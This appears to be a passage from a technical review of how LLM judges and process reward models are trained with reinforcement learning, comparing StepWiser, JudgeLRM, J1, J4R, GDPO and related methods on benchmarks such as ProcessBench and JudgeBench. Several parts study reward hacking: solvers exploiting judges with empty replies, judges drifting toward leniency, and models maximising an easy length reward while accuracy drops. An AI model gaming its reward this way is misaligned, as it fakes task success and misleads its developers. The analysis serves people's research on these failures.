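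Gadetsky and colleagues offer two explanations for uPRM's robustness to hacking. Learning without labels may have kept it from overfitting to patterns in the human labels, or reinforcement learning may produce more robust judges than the supervised training used for the other judge. To separate the two explanations, they trained a third judge by supervised learning on uPRM's labels. If that judge resists hacking, the labels explain the robustness, and if it fails quickly, the training method does. They ran this control but still describe the precise origin of the robustness as an open question.

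The control leaves at least one other explanation open. The objective for uPRM included a term that kept its probabilities spread out, and the supervised objective did not. A solver gains less from any single trick when the judge is rarely certain. If the third judge turned out to be easy to hack, the cause could be the loss of that term rather than the switch from reinforcement learning to supervised learning.

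The supervised judge failed on empty replies, but PRM800K consists of genuine attempts at mathematics problems. Even perfect labels on those attempts might not teach a judge how to grade an empty reply, so the result doesn't show that inaccurate labels make a safer judge either. Adding short and empty replies labelled "wrong" to the supervised judge's training data would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference comes from that gap.

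## StepWiser: training a judge on step labels by reinforcement learning

Most of the judges compared so far were classifiers trained to predict step labels. StepWiser, which Xiong and colleagues at Meta published in August 2025, trains a judge to write a rationale about each step and then give a verdict, and it uses the labels only to reward the verdict. The labels come from rollouts, so they contain the errors described above. The method also changes what counts as a step and how a success rate becomes a label.

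### Dividing a solution into chunks

Researchers often split a model's solution into steps at blank lines. This tends to separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so the judge has to assess a step that makes no claim.

Xiong and colleagues taught the solver to divide its own solutions into marked sections, which they call chunks. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide these into chunks. They told it to give each chunk a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one calculation, and to start a new chunk whenever the purpose changed. They discarded any solution whose text the larger model had altered and fine-tuned the solver on the rest.

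After this, the 7-billion-parameter solver wrote 6.8 chunks per solution, down from 9.9 steps, and still solved 73.3% of 500 MATH problems. Fewer divisions mean fewer places to run rollouts from. The training data also seems cleaner. At 1.5 billion parameters, judges trained by reinforcement learning on chunks scored four to five points higher on ProcessBench than those trained the same way on steps split at blank lines. The scores of supervised classifiers hardly changed.

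### Three rules for labelling a chunk

To make the labels, StepWiser selected 40,000 problems that the solver got right in some of 16 attempts and wrong in others. The solver then ran 16 rollouts from the end of every chunk. For example, 11 of 16 attempts might succeed from the problem alone, and 12, 13, 5 and 5 after four successive chunks.

Let Q be the success rate after a chunk and Q₀ the rate before it. Xiong and colleagues tried three rules for calling the chunk good:

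absolute rule: Q > 0

ratio rule: Q ÷ Q₀ > γ

effective-reward rule: Q + α(B − B₀) > 0, where B = 1 − (1 − Q)⁴

B is the chance that at least one of four attempts from that point succeeds, and B₀ is the same chance before the chunk. The rule that uses it adapts a 2024 proposal by Setlur and colleagues for rewarding progress. With γ and α both set to 0.8, the example gives:

| Chunk | Successes before → after | Absolute rule | Q ÷ Q₀ | Ratio rule | Effective reward | Effective-reward rule |
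|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 → 12 | good | 1.09 | good | 0.75 | good |
| 2 | 12 → 13 | good | 1.08 | good | 0.81 | good |
| 3 | 13 → 5 | good | 0.38 | bad | 0.13 | good |
| 4 | 5 → 5 | good | 1.00 | good | 0.31 | good |

Something went wrong in chunk 3, but only the ratio rule labels it bad. The effective-reward rule also takes account of change, but with a 5-in-16 chance of success per attempt, at least one of four attempts still succeeds 78% of the time, so B falls only from nearly 1 to 0.78. After 13 successes, this rule labels a chunk bad only if the count drops to 4 or fewer. It behaves like a somewhat stricter absolute rule that also catches large falls ending close to failure.

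The ratio rule labels chunk 4 as good because it made nothing worse, although it may build on the mistake in chunk 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a process reward model from final-answer labels, labels everything written so far instead of the latest step, so every label after an error is also "wrong". The choice makes no difference for a judge that only has to find the first error, but it would matter for a solver rewarded for every good chunk, because the ratio rule would reward it for building on a false result.

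A ratio of two counts is also noisier than either count. If a harmless chunk leaves the true success rate at 50%, two independent sets of 16 rollouts will give a ratio at or below a threshold of 0.8 about 28% of the time, and the chunk will be labeled "bad". With a threshold of 0.7, this happens about 17% of the time. After training classifiers with several thresholds, Xiong and colleagues chose 0.8 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for their 7-billion-parameter model.

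### Results on ProcessBench

The judge starts from the same chunk-writing model as the solver. For each chunk, GRPO samples four judgments and rewards those whose verdict matches the chunk's label. Before training, StepWiser drops prompts with the more common label until there are equal numbers of good and bad chunks.

The baseline is a supervised classifier that outputs "+" or "−" after each chunk. These are the average scores on ProcessBench:

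| Judge | Absolute labels | Ratio labels | Effective-reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier, supervised | 27.2 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| 1.5B generative judge, reinforcement learning | 36.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| 7B classifier, supervised | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| 7B generative judge, reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |

With effective-reward labels, the larger generative judge beat the classifier by 22 points. Sampling eight judgments per chunk and taking the majority raised its score from 61.9 to 64.1. The classifier that the Qwen team trained on human labels scored 56.5, and their final 7-billion-parameter judge scored 73.5. The comparison is rough because the Qwen judges started from a model specialised in mathematics.

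The results for the smaller judge do not support Xiong and colleagues' claim that labels based on change were consistently better for every model size. Absolute labels gave a score of 36.1, within a tenth of a point of ratio labels and above effective-reward labels. For the classifiers, the differences between labeling rules are too unstable to interpret, because an appendix gives the three 7B scores as 40.9, 38.7 and 38.7.

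For the 7B generative judge, the choice of labeling rule changed the score by seven or eight points. One likely reason is that a stronger solver recovers from more of its mistakes. The absolute rule requires at least one success in 16 rollouts, so it labels most of those mistakes as good. The smaller solver recovers less often, so its absolute labels should contain fewer such errors. This would also explain why the effective-reward rule did well despite accepting chunk 3 in the example, since it still rejects chunks after which success is rare but possible.

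### Written reasoning and reinforcement learning

StepWiser differs from the classifier in two respects, the written rationale and the reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues separated them by training a judge with reinforcement learning that gives its verdict directly. With ratio labels, the scores were:

| | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no rationale | 34.3 | 47.9 |
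| Reinforcement learning with rationale | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the smaller judge's gain, and the rationale adds only two points. For the larger judge, reinforcement learning and the rationale each add about 12 points. A rationale can help only as much as the model can reason about the problem, and the larger model reasons much better.

The team also trained judges with rationales but without reinforcement learning. They sampled judgments, kept those with the correct verdict and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The smaller judge scored 23.1 this way, slightly worse than the classifier. The training loss flattened early at both model sizes.

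Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from balancing the labels. The classifier read each solution whole, as a conversation with a mark after every chunk, which makes it hard to drop single chunks from the data. It therefore probably trained on the original mix, which had more good labels than bad, and its scores also lean toward accepting steps as good. With ratio labels, the 7B classifier accepted 78.5% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems but located only 37.5% of the errors in the flawed ones.

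Reinforcement learning has added much less when it followed stronger supervised training. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate a stronger model's written analyses of steps, which brought its ProcessBench score to 72.3. GRPO on hard, human-labeled examples from PRM800K then raised the score to 74.3. A judge that has already learned from good analyses may have less to learn by trial and error.

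### Drifting towards approval

Without balancing, the 7B judge trained on ratio labels fell from 60.5 to 47.9. This happens to be the same score as the judge without a rationale, but the two failed differently. Leaving out the rationale made the judge worse at recognising both errors and sound work on most of the problem sets. Leaving out the balancing made it far more lenient:

| Problem set | Errors located, balanced → unbalanced | Sound solutions accepted, balanced → unbalanced |
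|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5% → 42.5% | 80.0% → 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% → 41.6% | 72.6% → 80.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2% → 29.8% | 48.2% → 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% → 29.4% | 50.2% → 49.6% |

Even the lenient judge rejected half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. A judge accepts a solution only if it approves every step, so a judge that approves 93% of sound steps will accept just under half of sound ten-step solutions.

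The share of good labels behind this drop in score may have been higher than the 56.5% that Xiong and colleagues report before balancing, which seems too close to half to cause such a large drop. They measured that share on the smaller model's data with a threshold of 0.8, while the drop is for the larger model with a threshold of 0.7, which lets more chunks pass. With absolute labels, 70.2% of the smaller model's chunks were good. Removing the balancing also lowered the larger judge's score by 13.8 points with absolute labels and 12.5 with effective-reward labels.

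Even a small surplus of good labels can bias a judge towards approving chunks it cannot tell apart. If 56.5% of those chunks have good labels, approving all of them gives an average reward of 0.565, while rejecting all of them gives 0.435. GRPO then makes the bias hard to undo, because a group in which all four judgments approve a bad chunk produces no update.

Training can also make a judge too strict. In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge alongside a solver that initially got most problems wrong, and the judge soon rejected every solution. In the terms of *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), this judge became over-critical, whereas the unbalanced StepWiser judge became under-critical.

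Zha and colleagues kept all their data and gave more weight to judgments of the rarer kind of solution, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. If one solution in five is correct, judgments of correct solutions count twice as much as judgments of incorrect ones, which reduces the imbalance from 4:1 to 2:1. This weighting was enough to stop the collapse. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains a judge of scientific answers, uses equal numbers of right and wrong examples, as StepWiser does.

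### When all four judgments agree

In early runs, the StepWiser judge stopped improving after about 200 updates. Its entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, had dropped quickly, especially in the 7-billion-parameter model. The four judgments on a chunk then nearly always had the same verdict, which left GRPO with no gradient.

The remedy came from *DAPO* and concerns a limit in GRPO. When a sampled output does well, an update raises the probability of its tokens, but normally only until a token is 1.2 times as likely as when the judge wrote the output. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it. The limit therefore mostly holds back unusual wordings, including the openings of rationales that might have led to a different verdict.

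Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower limit, which governs decreases, at 0.8. In the run they plot, entropy stayed higher and the judge later earned more reward. Training then lasted 800 updates.

A looser limit helps when the four judgments agree because the judge has become repetitive, but not when they agree because the judge is usually right.

### Search and data selection

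A step judge can also steer a solver while it works. Xiong and colleagues had the solver write one chunk at a time and had the judge assess each one. If the judge rejected a chunk, the solver deleted it and tried again from the same point, up to five times.

With the ratio-trained judge, this search raised the 7B solver's accuracy from 57.4% to 63.3%, averaged over 500 MATH problems and 1,000 held-out problems from the training collection. The best classifier reached 61.5%. For the 1.5B solver, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.9%, compared with 35.2% for the best classifier. The ratio-trained judge's lead over the best classifier was about two points in search, compared with more than 20 points on ProcessBench.

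The final solutions were about as long as before, but producing them took more computation. On the MATH problems, the smaller solver discarded 885 tokens for every 596 it kept, and the larger one discarded 295 for every 653. These counts exclude the rationale the judge wrote for each chunk. The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the same computation to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. Earlier step judges often failed to beat such a baseline.

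The team also used the judge to choose training data. For each problem, they picked the solver's correct solution with the highest average chunk score, then fine-tuned the solver on these picks. The solver's average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%. Picking by final answer alone raised it to 60.9%, and picking with the best classifier raised it to 61.9%. The difference between the judge and that classifier is 16 of the 1,500 test problems.

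### Step labels against outcome labels

Xiong and colleagues conclude that step labels teach a judge far more than outcome labels do. Their evidence is the gap between their own 61.9 and the 43.9 of RL-TANGO, the judge that Zha and colleagues trained on final-answer labels. The two judges differ in much more than their labels:

| | StepWiser | RL-TANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned, then taught to write chunks | Qwen2.5-7B base model |
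| Input | Solution so far and one new chunk | Whole solution |
| Reward | 1 for matching the chunk's label | 1 for the right verdict on the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for format |
| Solver | Fixed | Trained together with the judge |
| Updates to the judge | 800 | About 140 at most |
| Problems | 40,000, filtered by difficulty | 455,000 from another collection |

The StepWiser results list RL-TANGO as built on the instruction-tuned model, but Zha and colleagues started from the base model. The difference in input could also matter a good deal, because StepWiser writes a separate rationale for every chunk and so uses more computation on each solution, which might improve its verdicts regardless of the labels it was trained on. Supporting the claim would require an ablation that keeps the judge the same but replaces the chunk labels with final-answer labels, and StepWiser does not include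 one.

Later results cast doubt on the general form of the claim. The TIPS method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) also rewards only the verdict on the final answer. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned judge rose from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version that reasons at length before answering rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

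The same paper trained a judge of that size on rollout labels, using the *SCAN* method, and it scored 61.7. That judge was a classifier, so its score does not show that outcome labels are better. Before any training, the instruction-tuned model scored higher than 61.7 when prompted to write a rationale. The format also mattered for TIPS, since training improved its ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote a rationale but by only 0.7 points when it had to output its labels without one.

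*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* offers a mathematical argument for why outcome rewards can teach a judge to check steps. It gives a lower bound on the information that the rationale contains about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − h(error rate) − H(outcome given the steps)

H(outcome) is the judge's uncertainty about the final answer before it starts to reason. The function h converts the judge's final error rate into bits, and the last term is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge knew which steps were right. Suppose the judge starts out considering two outcomes equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which h converts to 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero, and the rationale must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about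 the steps.

That guarantee is weak because the outcome is either right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed one bit. Identifying one faulty step among eight equally likely ones takes three bits. A judge could therefore satisfy the bound by detecting that a solution contains an error without identifying which step is wrong.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model family and size behind the larger StepWiser judge, was trained only on outcome labels, its verdicts on final answers improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures and kept its gains. The paper suggests that the weaker model found a shortcut to the final verdict. Outcome labels may therefore be enough for a model that already checks solutions step by step, while step labels may be more useful for one that doesn't.

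A judge's ability to locate errors is also weak evidence that its explanations are accurate. Two annotators examined 60 judgments by the instruction-tuned TIPS judge. It located the first error correctly in 47, but explained the error inaccurately in 9 of those. StepWiser's rewards would not prevent inaccurate explanations either, because they depend only on the verdict for each chunk.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, though it puts them on steps of the judge's own reasoning. Its judge compares two answers criterion by criterion before choosing one, and a second model supplies rewards for the verdicts on individual criteria. Every version with rewards on the reasoning did better than an outcome-only GRPO baseline. Without the criterion rewards, the outcome reward kept rising while agreement on the criteria dropped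 sharply, because the judge had learned to adjust its criterion verdicts to fit its final choice.

An equally direct test for solution steps would train two copies of one judge with the same solutions and format, rewarding one copy for its verdict on each chunk and the other for its final verdict.

### Cost and long reasoning traces

For the 7B model, labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors (some 2,700 processor-hours), and training the judge took about five days (960 processor-hours). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes a label that takes less computation to produce, based on how far a step moves the model towards the reference answer. On ProcessBench, judges trained on these labels ranked correct steps above incorrect ones more reliably than judges trained on absolute rollout labels or on the labels of Setlur and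 colleagues.

Xiong and colleagues did not apply StepWiser to models that reason at length before they answer because it would take too much compute. A trace from one of these models has more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when split at blank lines. Sixteen rollouts per step would take at least 2,400 completions per solution, compared with about 110 for the 7B solver's 6.8 chunks. They expect chunking to help more on these long traces than on short solutions, but did not test this.

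Even with unlimited computation, the labels would be harder to interpret because these models often go back and correct their mistakes. If a solver reliably corrects a wrong step, its success rate hardly changes, and both the absolute rule and the ratio rule label the step as good. The filter that Xie and colleagues apply to self-correcting rollouts addresses the same problem but requires another model call for each successful rollout.

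StepWiser is also limited because its judge is given nothing after the chunk it is judging, so it can treat a trial step as an error when the solver later abandons it. The GPRM judge is given the later steps too, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a judge placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Most of the improvement came from no longer penalising detours.

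A finished trace already contains the later steps, so reading them takes little extra work. In a search like StepWiser's, the later steps do not exist yet, so the solver has to complete the whole solution before GPRM can judge the next step.

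## JudgeLRM and J1: extra rewards on the verdict

A developer can add reward terms for the verdict itself instead of collecting step labels. JudgeLRM and J1, both from the spring of 2025, tried this with GRPO. JudgeLRM rewards the scores behind the verdict, and J1 makes the reward depend on the verdict staying the same when the two answers are swapped.

### JudgeLRM's reward

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters to compare two answers to a request. The judge reasons in writing and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. The higher score wins, and equal scores mean a tie. GPT-4 supplied the reference scores for the 100,000 training pairs. The reward is the sum of four terms:

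| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reasoning and scores correctly marked and in order | +1 |
| | A score outside 1–10 | −0.5 |
| | Severe formatting error | −1 |
| Order | Scores rank the answers as the reference scores do | +2 |
| | They do not | −1.5 |
| Closeness | Both scores match the reference exactly | +1 |
| | Order correct, and the two errors add up to 2 or less | +0.6 |
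| Margin | Order correct, and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference | +0.2 |

A perfect judgment earns 4.2. A tidy judgment with the wrong order earns −0.5, whatever its scores.

### What the margin bonus pays for

Chen and colleagues call the last term a confidence reward. Suppose the reference scores are 7 and 5:

| Judge's scores | Sum of the two errors | Gap | Reward |
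|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 8, 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 7, 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 10, 1 | 7 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 8, 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 6, 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The scores 7 and 6 are closer to the reference than 8 and 4, but they earn a smaller reward because they understate the difference. Overstating the difference is therefore safer when the reference is uncertain. For example, if the reference is equally likely to be (7, 6), (7, 5) or (7, 4), answering (7, 5) earns 3.87 on average and answering (7, 4) earns 3.93.

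The closeness term limits exaggeration, since a judge that exaggerates too far loses 0.6 in reward to keep 0.2. But the term has no such effect when the judge has no chance of getting close. The penalty for a wrong order is the same whether the gap is one point or nine, so a wide gap adds no risk. Rewards that elicit true probabilities, the subject of the next section, penalize confident mistakes more heavily.

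Like any small bonus under GRPO, the margin bonus can determine a whole update when every judgment in a group ranks the responses correctly and gives scores that are close but not exact.

### The ablations on PandaLM

Chen and colleagues tested variants of the 7-billion-parameter judge on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that people had labelled as a win, a loss or a tie. They measured agreement, which is the share of verdicts that match the label, and F1, which combines precision and recall.

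| Reward | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 78.28 | 75.05 |
| Without closeness and margin | 75.78 | 70.36 |
| All four, plus a bonus for longer reasoning | 78.28 | 71.34 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two extra content terms matter and that encouraging verbosity hurts. Both conclusions depend heavily on ties, which make up about a tenth of the test set but get a third of the weight in F1, because it appears to average the three kinds of verdict equally. With ties excluded, F1 is 83.47 for the full reward and 82.44 for what seems to be the same ablation. That gap is about one point, or ten pairs, compared with 4.7 points when ties are included. Rewarding closeness to the reference scores may therefore mainly teach a judge when to declare a tie. The ablation removes the closeness and margin terms together, so it can't show whether the margin bonus helps.

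The length bonus added 0.2 when the reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and subtracted 1 when it reached the token limit. It changed the mix of verdicts but not the level of agreement. It was also a weak test, because the bonus has no effect once every judgment in a group passes 120 tokens, and the rationales that Chen and colleagues print run to a few hundred words.

JudgeLRM's reward has no term for the order of the answers. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict when the answers were swapped in 84.5% of cases, up from 77.1% for the model it started from. It favored whichever answer came first in 5.4% of pairs, down from 13.0%, and whichever came second in about 10%, as before. The gap between these two biases therefore grew from 3.0 to 4.7 points and now favors the second answer, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as more balanced.

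Other groups later tested JudgeLRM on harder material and did not find the gains it had shown on PandaLM. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, used JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs from mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. JudgeLRM was right in both orders on 33.7% of pairs, against 38.9% for its starting model, though systematic problems with its output format lowered its score. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, measured accuracy only on outputs they could parse, and JudgeLRM still did no better than its starting model. It scored 55.8% against 57.7% on JudgeBench, and 76.3% against 78.8% on RewardBench, a general test of judges.

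### J1: the same verdict in both orders

J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta released in May 2025, uses no reference scores or human preferences. Its 22,000 training pairs are synthetic. For 5,000 mathematics problems, each pair contains a correct answer and a sampled solution that reached a wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real users, a model produced the worse answer by writing a distorted version of the request and answering that, so the answer is fluent but addresses a slightly different question. Every pair has a reference verdict because the developers know which answer is worse.

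The basic reward depends on the verdict alone. To counter position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. In one version, they also gave a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both orders.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in each way and tested it on PPE Correctness, 12,700 pairs built from benchmarks with checkable answers. The first column below shows position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders. The last column shows the average of its accuracies in the two orders.

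| Pairwise judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips | Accuracy in one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| One random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 58.0 |
| Both orders, basic reward | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |

Showing the judge both orders had almost no effect by itself. The consistency reward cut the flips by eight points and raised position-consistent accuracy by nearly five, a clear effect on a set this large. But accuracy in a single order did not rise, so the judge became more consistent without getting better at telling the answers apart. Of the pairs that stopped flipping, about as many must have become wrong in both orders as right in both. A user who runs every comparison twice therefore gets more consistent verdicts but loses some of the flips that would have shown the judge was unsure.

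On JudgeBench the consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%, a gain of 12 pairs out of 350. Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless left it out of J1's main comparisons, which use the judges trained on both orders with the basic reward.

### A judge that sees one answer at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train their single-answer judge, which scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and so has no position bias. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it scores the better answer higher, so training doesn't require reference scores.

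On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter single-answer judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave equal scores on 9.4%. Its accuracy was ten points above the best pairwise judge's position-consistent accuracy, but most of that advantage comes from how the results are counted. If ties were broken at random, the single-answer judge would be right on 58.5% of pairs, the same as the pairwise judges in a single order. On JudgeBench, it would reach 61.7% with ties broken this way, against 57.3% for the pairwise judge with the basic reward, so it may have a real lead, though the set is small.

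Averaging several sampled scores for each answer is an easy way to reduce ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer, the 70-billion-parameter single-answer judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness. A pairwise judge of the same size reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts, so with that much sampling, removing position bias by design did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. On PPE's other half, which records human preferences, the pairwise judge still scored slightly higher, 67.0% to 65.1%.

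### J1's other reward terms

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried two additions to the basic reward, a penalty for wrong verdicts and a reward for marking off the reasoning correctly:

| Reward for the 8B pairwise judge | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct verdict | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Plus a penalty for a wrong one | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
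| Plus a format reward | 58.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |

They report that both additions slightly degrade performance, but the penalty may have had no effect. GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. If every judgment earns one of the two values, the penalty cannot change what the judge learns, and the differences between the first two rows are due to chance.

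The second row therefore gives a useful measure of chance. Two runs with the same effective reward differed by 0.1 points on PPE Correctness, but by 2.6 on RM-Bench, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. The format reward's effects are mostly smaller than these, so it appears to have made no noticeable difference. The consistency reward gained 3.4 points on JudgeBench, only slightly more than the 2.9-point difference between the two runs, so the main evidence for it is its result on the larger benchmark.

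In another comparison, a pairwise judge that wrote two scores and received a reward of 1 for ranking the answers correctly did about as well as one that only named the winner. The reward had no closeness or margin term. The order of the scores seems to have been enough for choosing between two answers.

### J4R: order invariance in the advantage

J1's consistency reward provides no training signal in the worst case, when a judge always prefers whichever answer comes first. That judge is never right in both orders, so it always earns 0, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The basic reward fails here too. Every judgment earns 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so rewards don't vary within either order's group and neither group produces an update.

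J4R, a judge from Salesforce that also dates from May 2025, changes the learning algorithm instead of the reward. For each pair, the judge writes 16 judgments in one order and 16 in the other, and the advantage has two parts:

advantage = (reward − mean of all 32) ÷ standard deviation of all 32 + (reward − mean of its own 16) ÷ standard deviation of its own 16

The first part compares judgments across the two orders, and the second is ordinary GRPO within one order. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the second part is always zero, but the first part is +1 for every correct judgment and −1 for every wrong one. Each update applies to the order that the judge read, so the judge learns to stop choosing the first answer when it is worse.

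Xu and colleagues compared this method with the usual remedies, starting each time from the same 7-billion-parameter judge and the same 10,000 pairs. They tested on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. They measured position-consistent accuracy and consistency, which is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | Consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | Consistency |
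|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders, same number of updates | 51.1 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 71.6 |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders, twice the training | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Cross-order part only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| Both parts (J4R) | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

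The full method scored 5.1 points higher on one benchmark and 3.0 points higher on the other than training for twice as long on every pair in both orders. As in J1, duplicating the data alone helped little.

The size of the gain is harder to explain. Training with something close to the within-order part alone (the third row of the table) gained 2.0 and 1.1 points over no training, and the cross-order part alone gained almost nothing. Together they gained more than seven points on each benchmark. Adding the two parts also roughly doubles the size of the advantage, which weakens the penalty that keeps the judge near its starting point. A run that averaged the parts would separate that effect from the benefit of comparing orders. The gain also depends on the number of judgments. On ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R scored 40.9 with 16 judgments per pair, 40.7 with 24 and 45.0 with 32, so with 16 or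 24 it was no better than ordinary GRPO.

The training had a cost outside reasoning tasks. On HHH, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

### Equal totals from different terms

J4R's reward has a second term, for format, that Xu and colleagues hardly discuss. A judgment earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then gains 0.5 if its format is correct and loses 0.5 if it is not. If a program can still read the verdict, a correct verdict in a broken format therefore totals 0.5, the same as a wrong verdict in a correct format.

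Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, examine what happens when developers add rewards together before GRPO normalises them. Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and only then adds up the results:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) ÷ group standard deviation of r_k

advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

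The weights w set the importance of each reward. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Here are both methods on four judgments with J4R's two terms and equal weights, leaving out the last step:

| Judgment | Verdict reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
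| Right verdict, broken format | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong verdict, correct format | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong verdict, correct format | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong verdict, broken format | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the rewards are added before normalisation, GRPO gives the two tidy wrong verdicts the same advantage as the only right one. Normalising each reward separately gives the right verdict a larger advantage, because fewer verdicts were right than were tidy.

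Adding the rewards before normalizing them also hides how much better one judgment is than another. In a group of two, a judgment that scores higher on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other. With GDPO, scoring higher on both gives twice the advantage.

GDPO does not always restore the lost information. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. They state that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when summed with equal weights.

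Normalising each reward separately can also rank a wrong verdict above a right one. Suppose two of four judgments reach the right verdict, and one of those two is the only judgment that breaks the format. It gets +1 for its verdict but −1.73 for its format, because format failures are rarer in the group. Its total is −0.73, below the −0.42 given to the well-formatted judgments with wrong verdicts. AdaGuard describes separate normalisation as giving every reward an equal vote, which gives too much weight to a less important reward such as format.

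The weights can correct this. With a weight of 0.25 on format, the same two kinds of judgment get +0.57 and −0.86. Weights also limit the influence of a small bonus, because GDPO applies them after dividing by the standard deviation. The bonus of 0.05 in the earlier example would contribute 0.09 instead of 1.73.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models that call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code, but not on judges. In the tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and followed the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When they tried a simpler remedy, dropping the division by the standard deviation, the model never produced the required format.

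Their mathematics experiments show how a model can maximize an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. A 7-billion-parameter model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%. JudgeLRM's closeness and margin terms already follow this rule, since a judgment with the wrong order receives neither.

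### JudgePanel: four rewards on a simulated discussion

JudgePanel (August 2026) applies GDPO to a judge. Qian and colleagues at Amazon first had several large models assess pairs of answers, discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict. They then taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write such a discussion by itself, with three speakers and a final judge. Finally, they trained the model by reinforcement learning with four rewards, which covered the outcome and the discussion's quality, efficiency and format.

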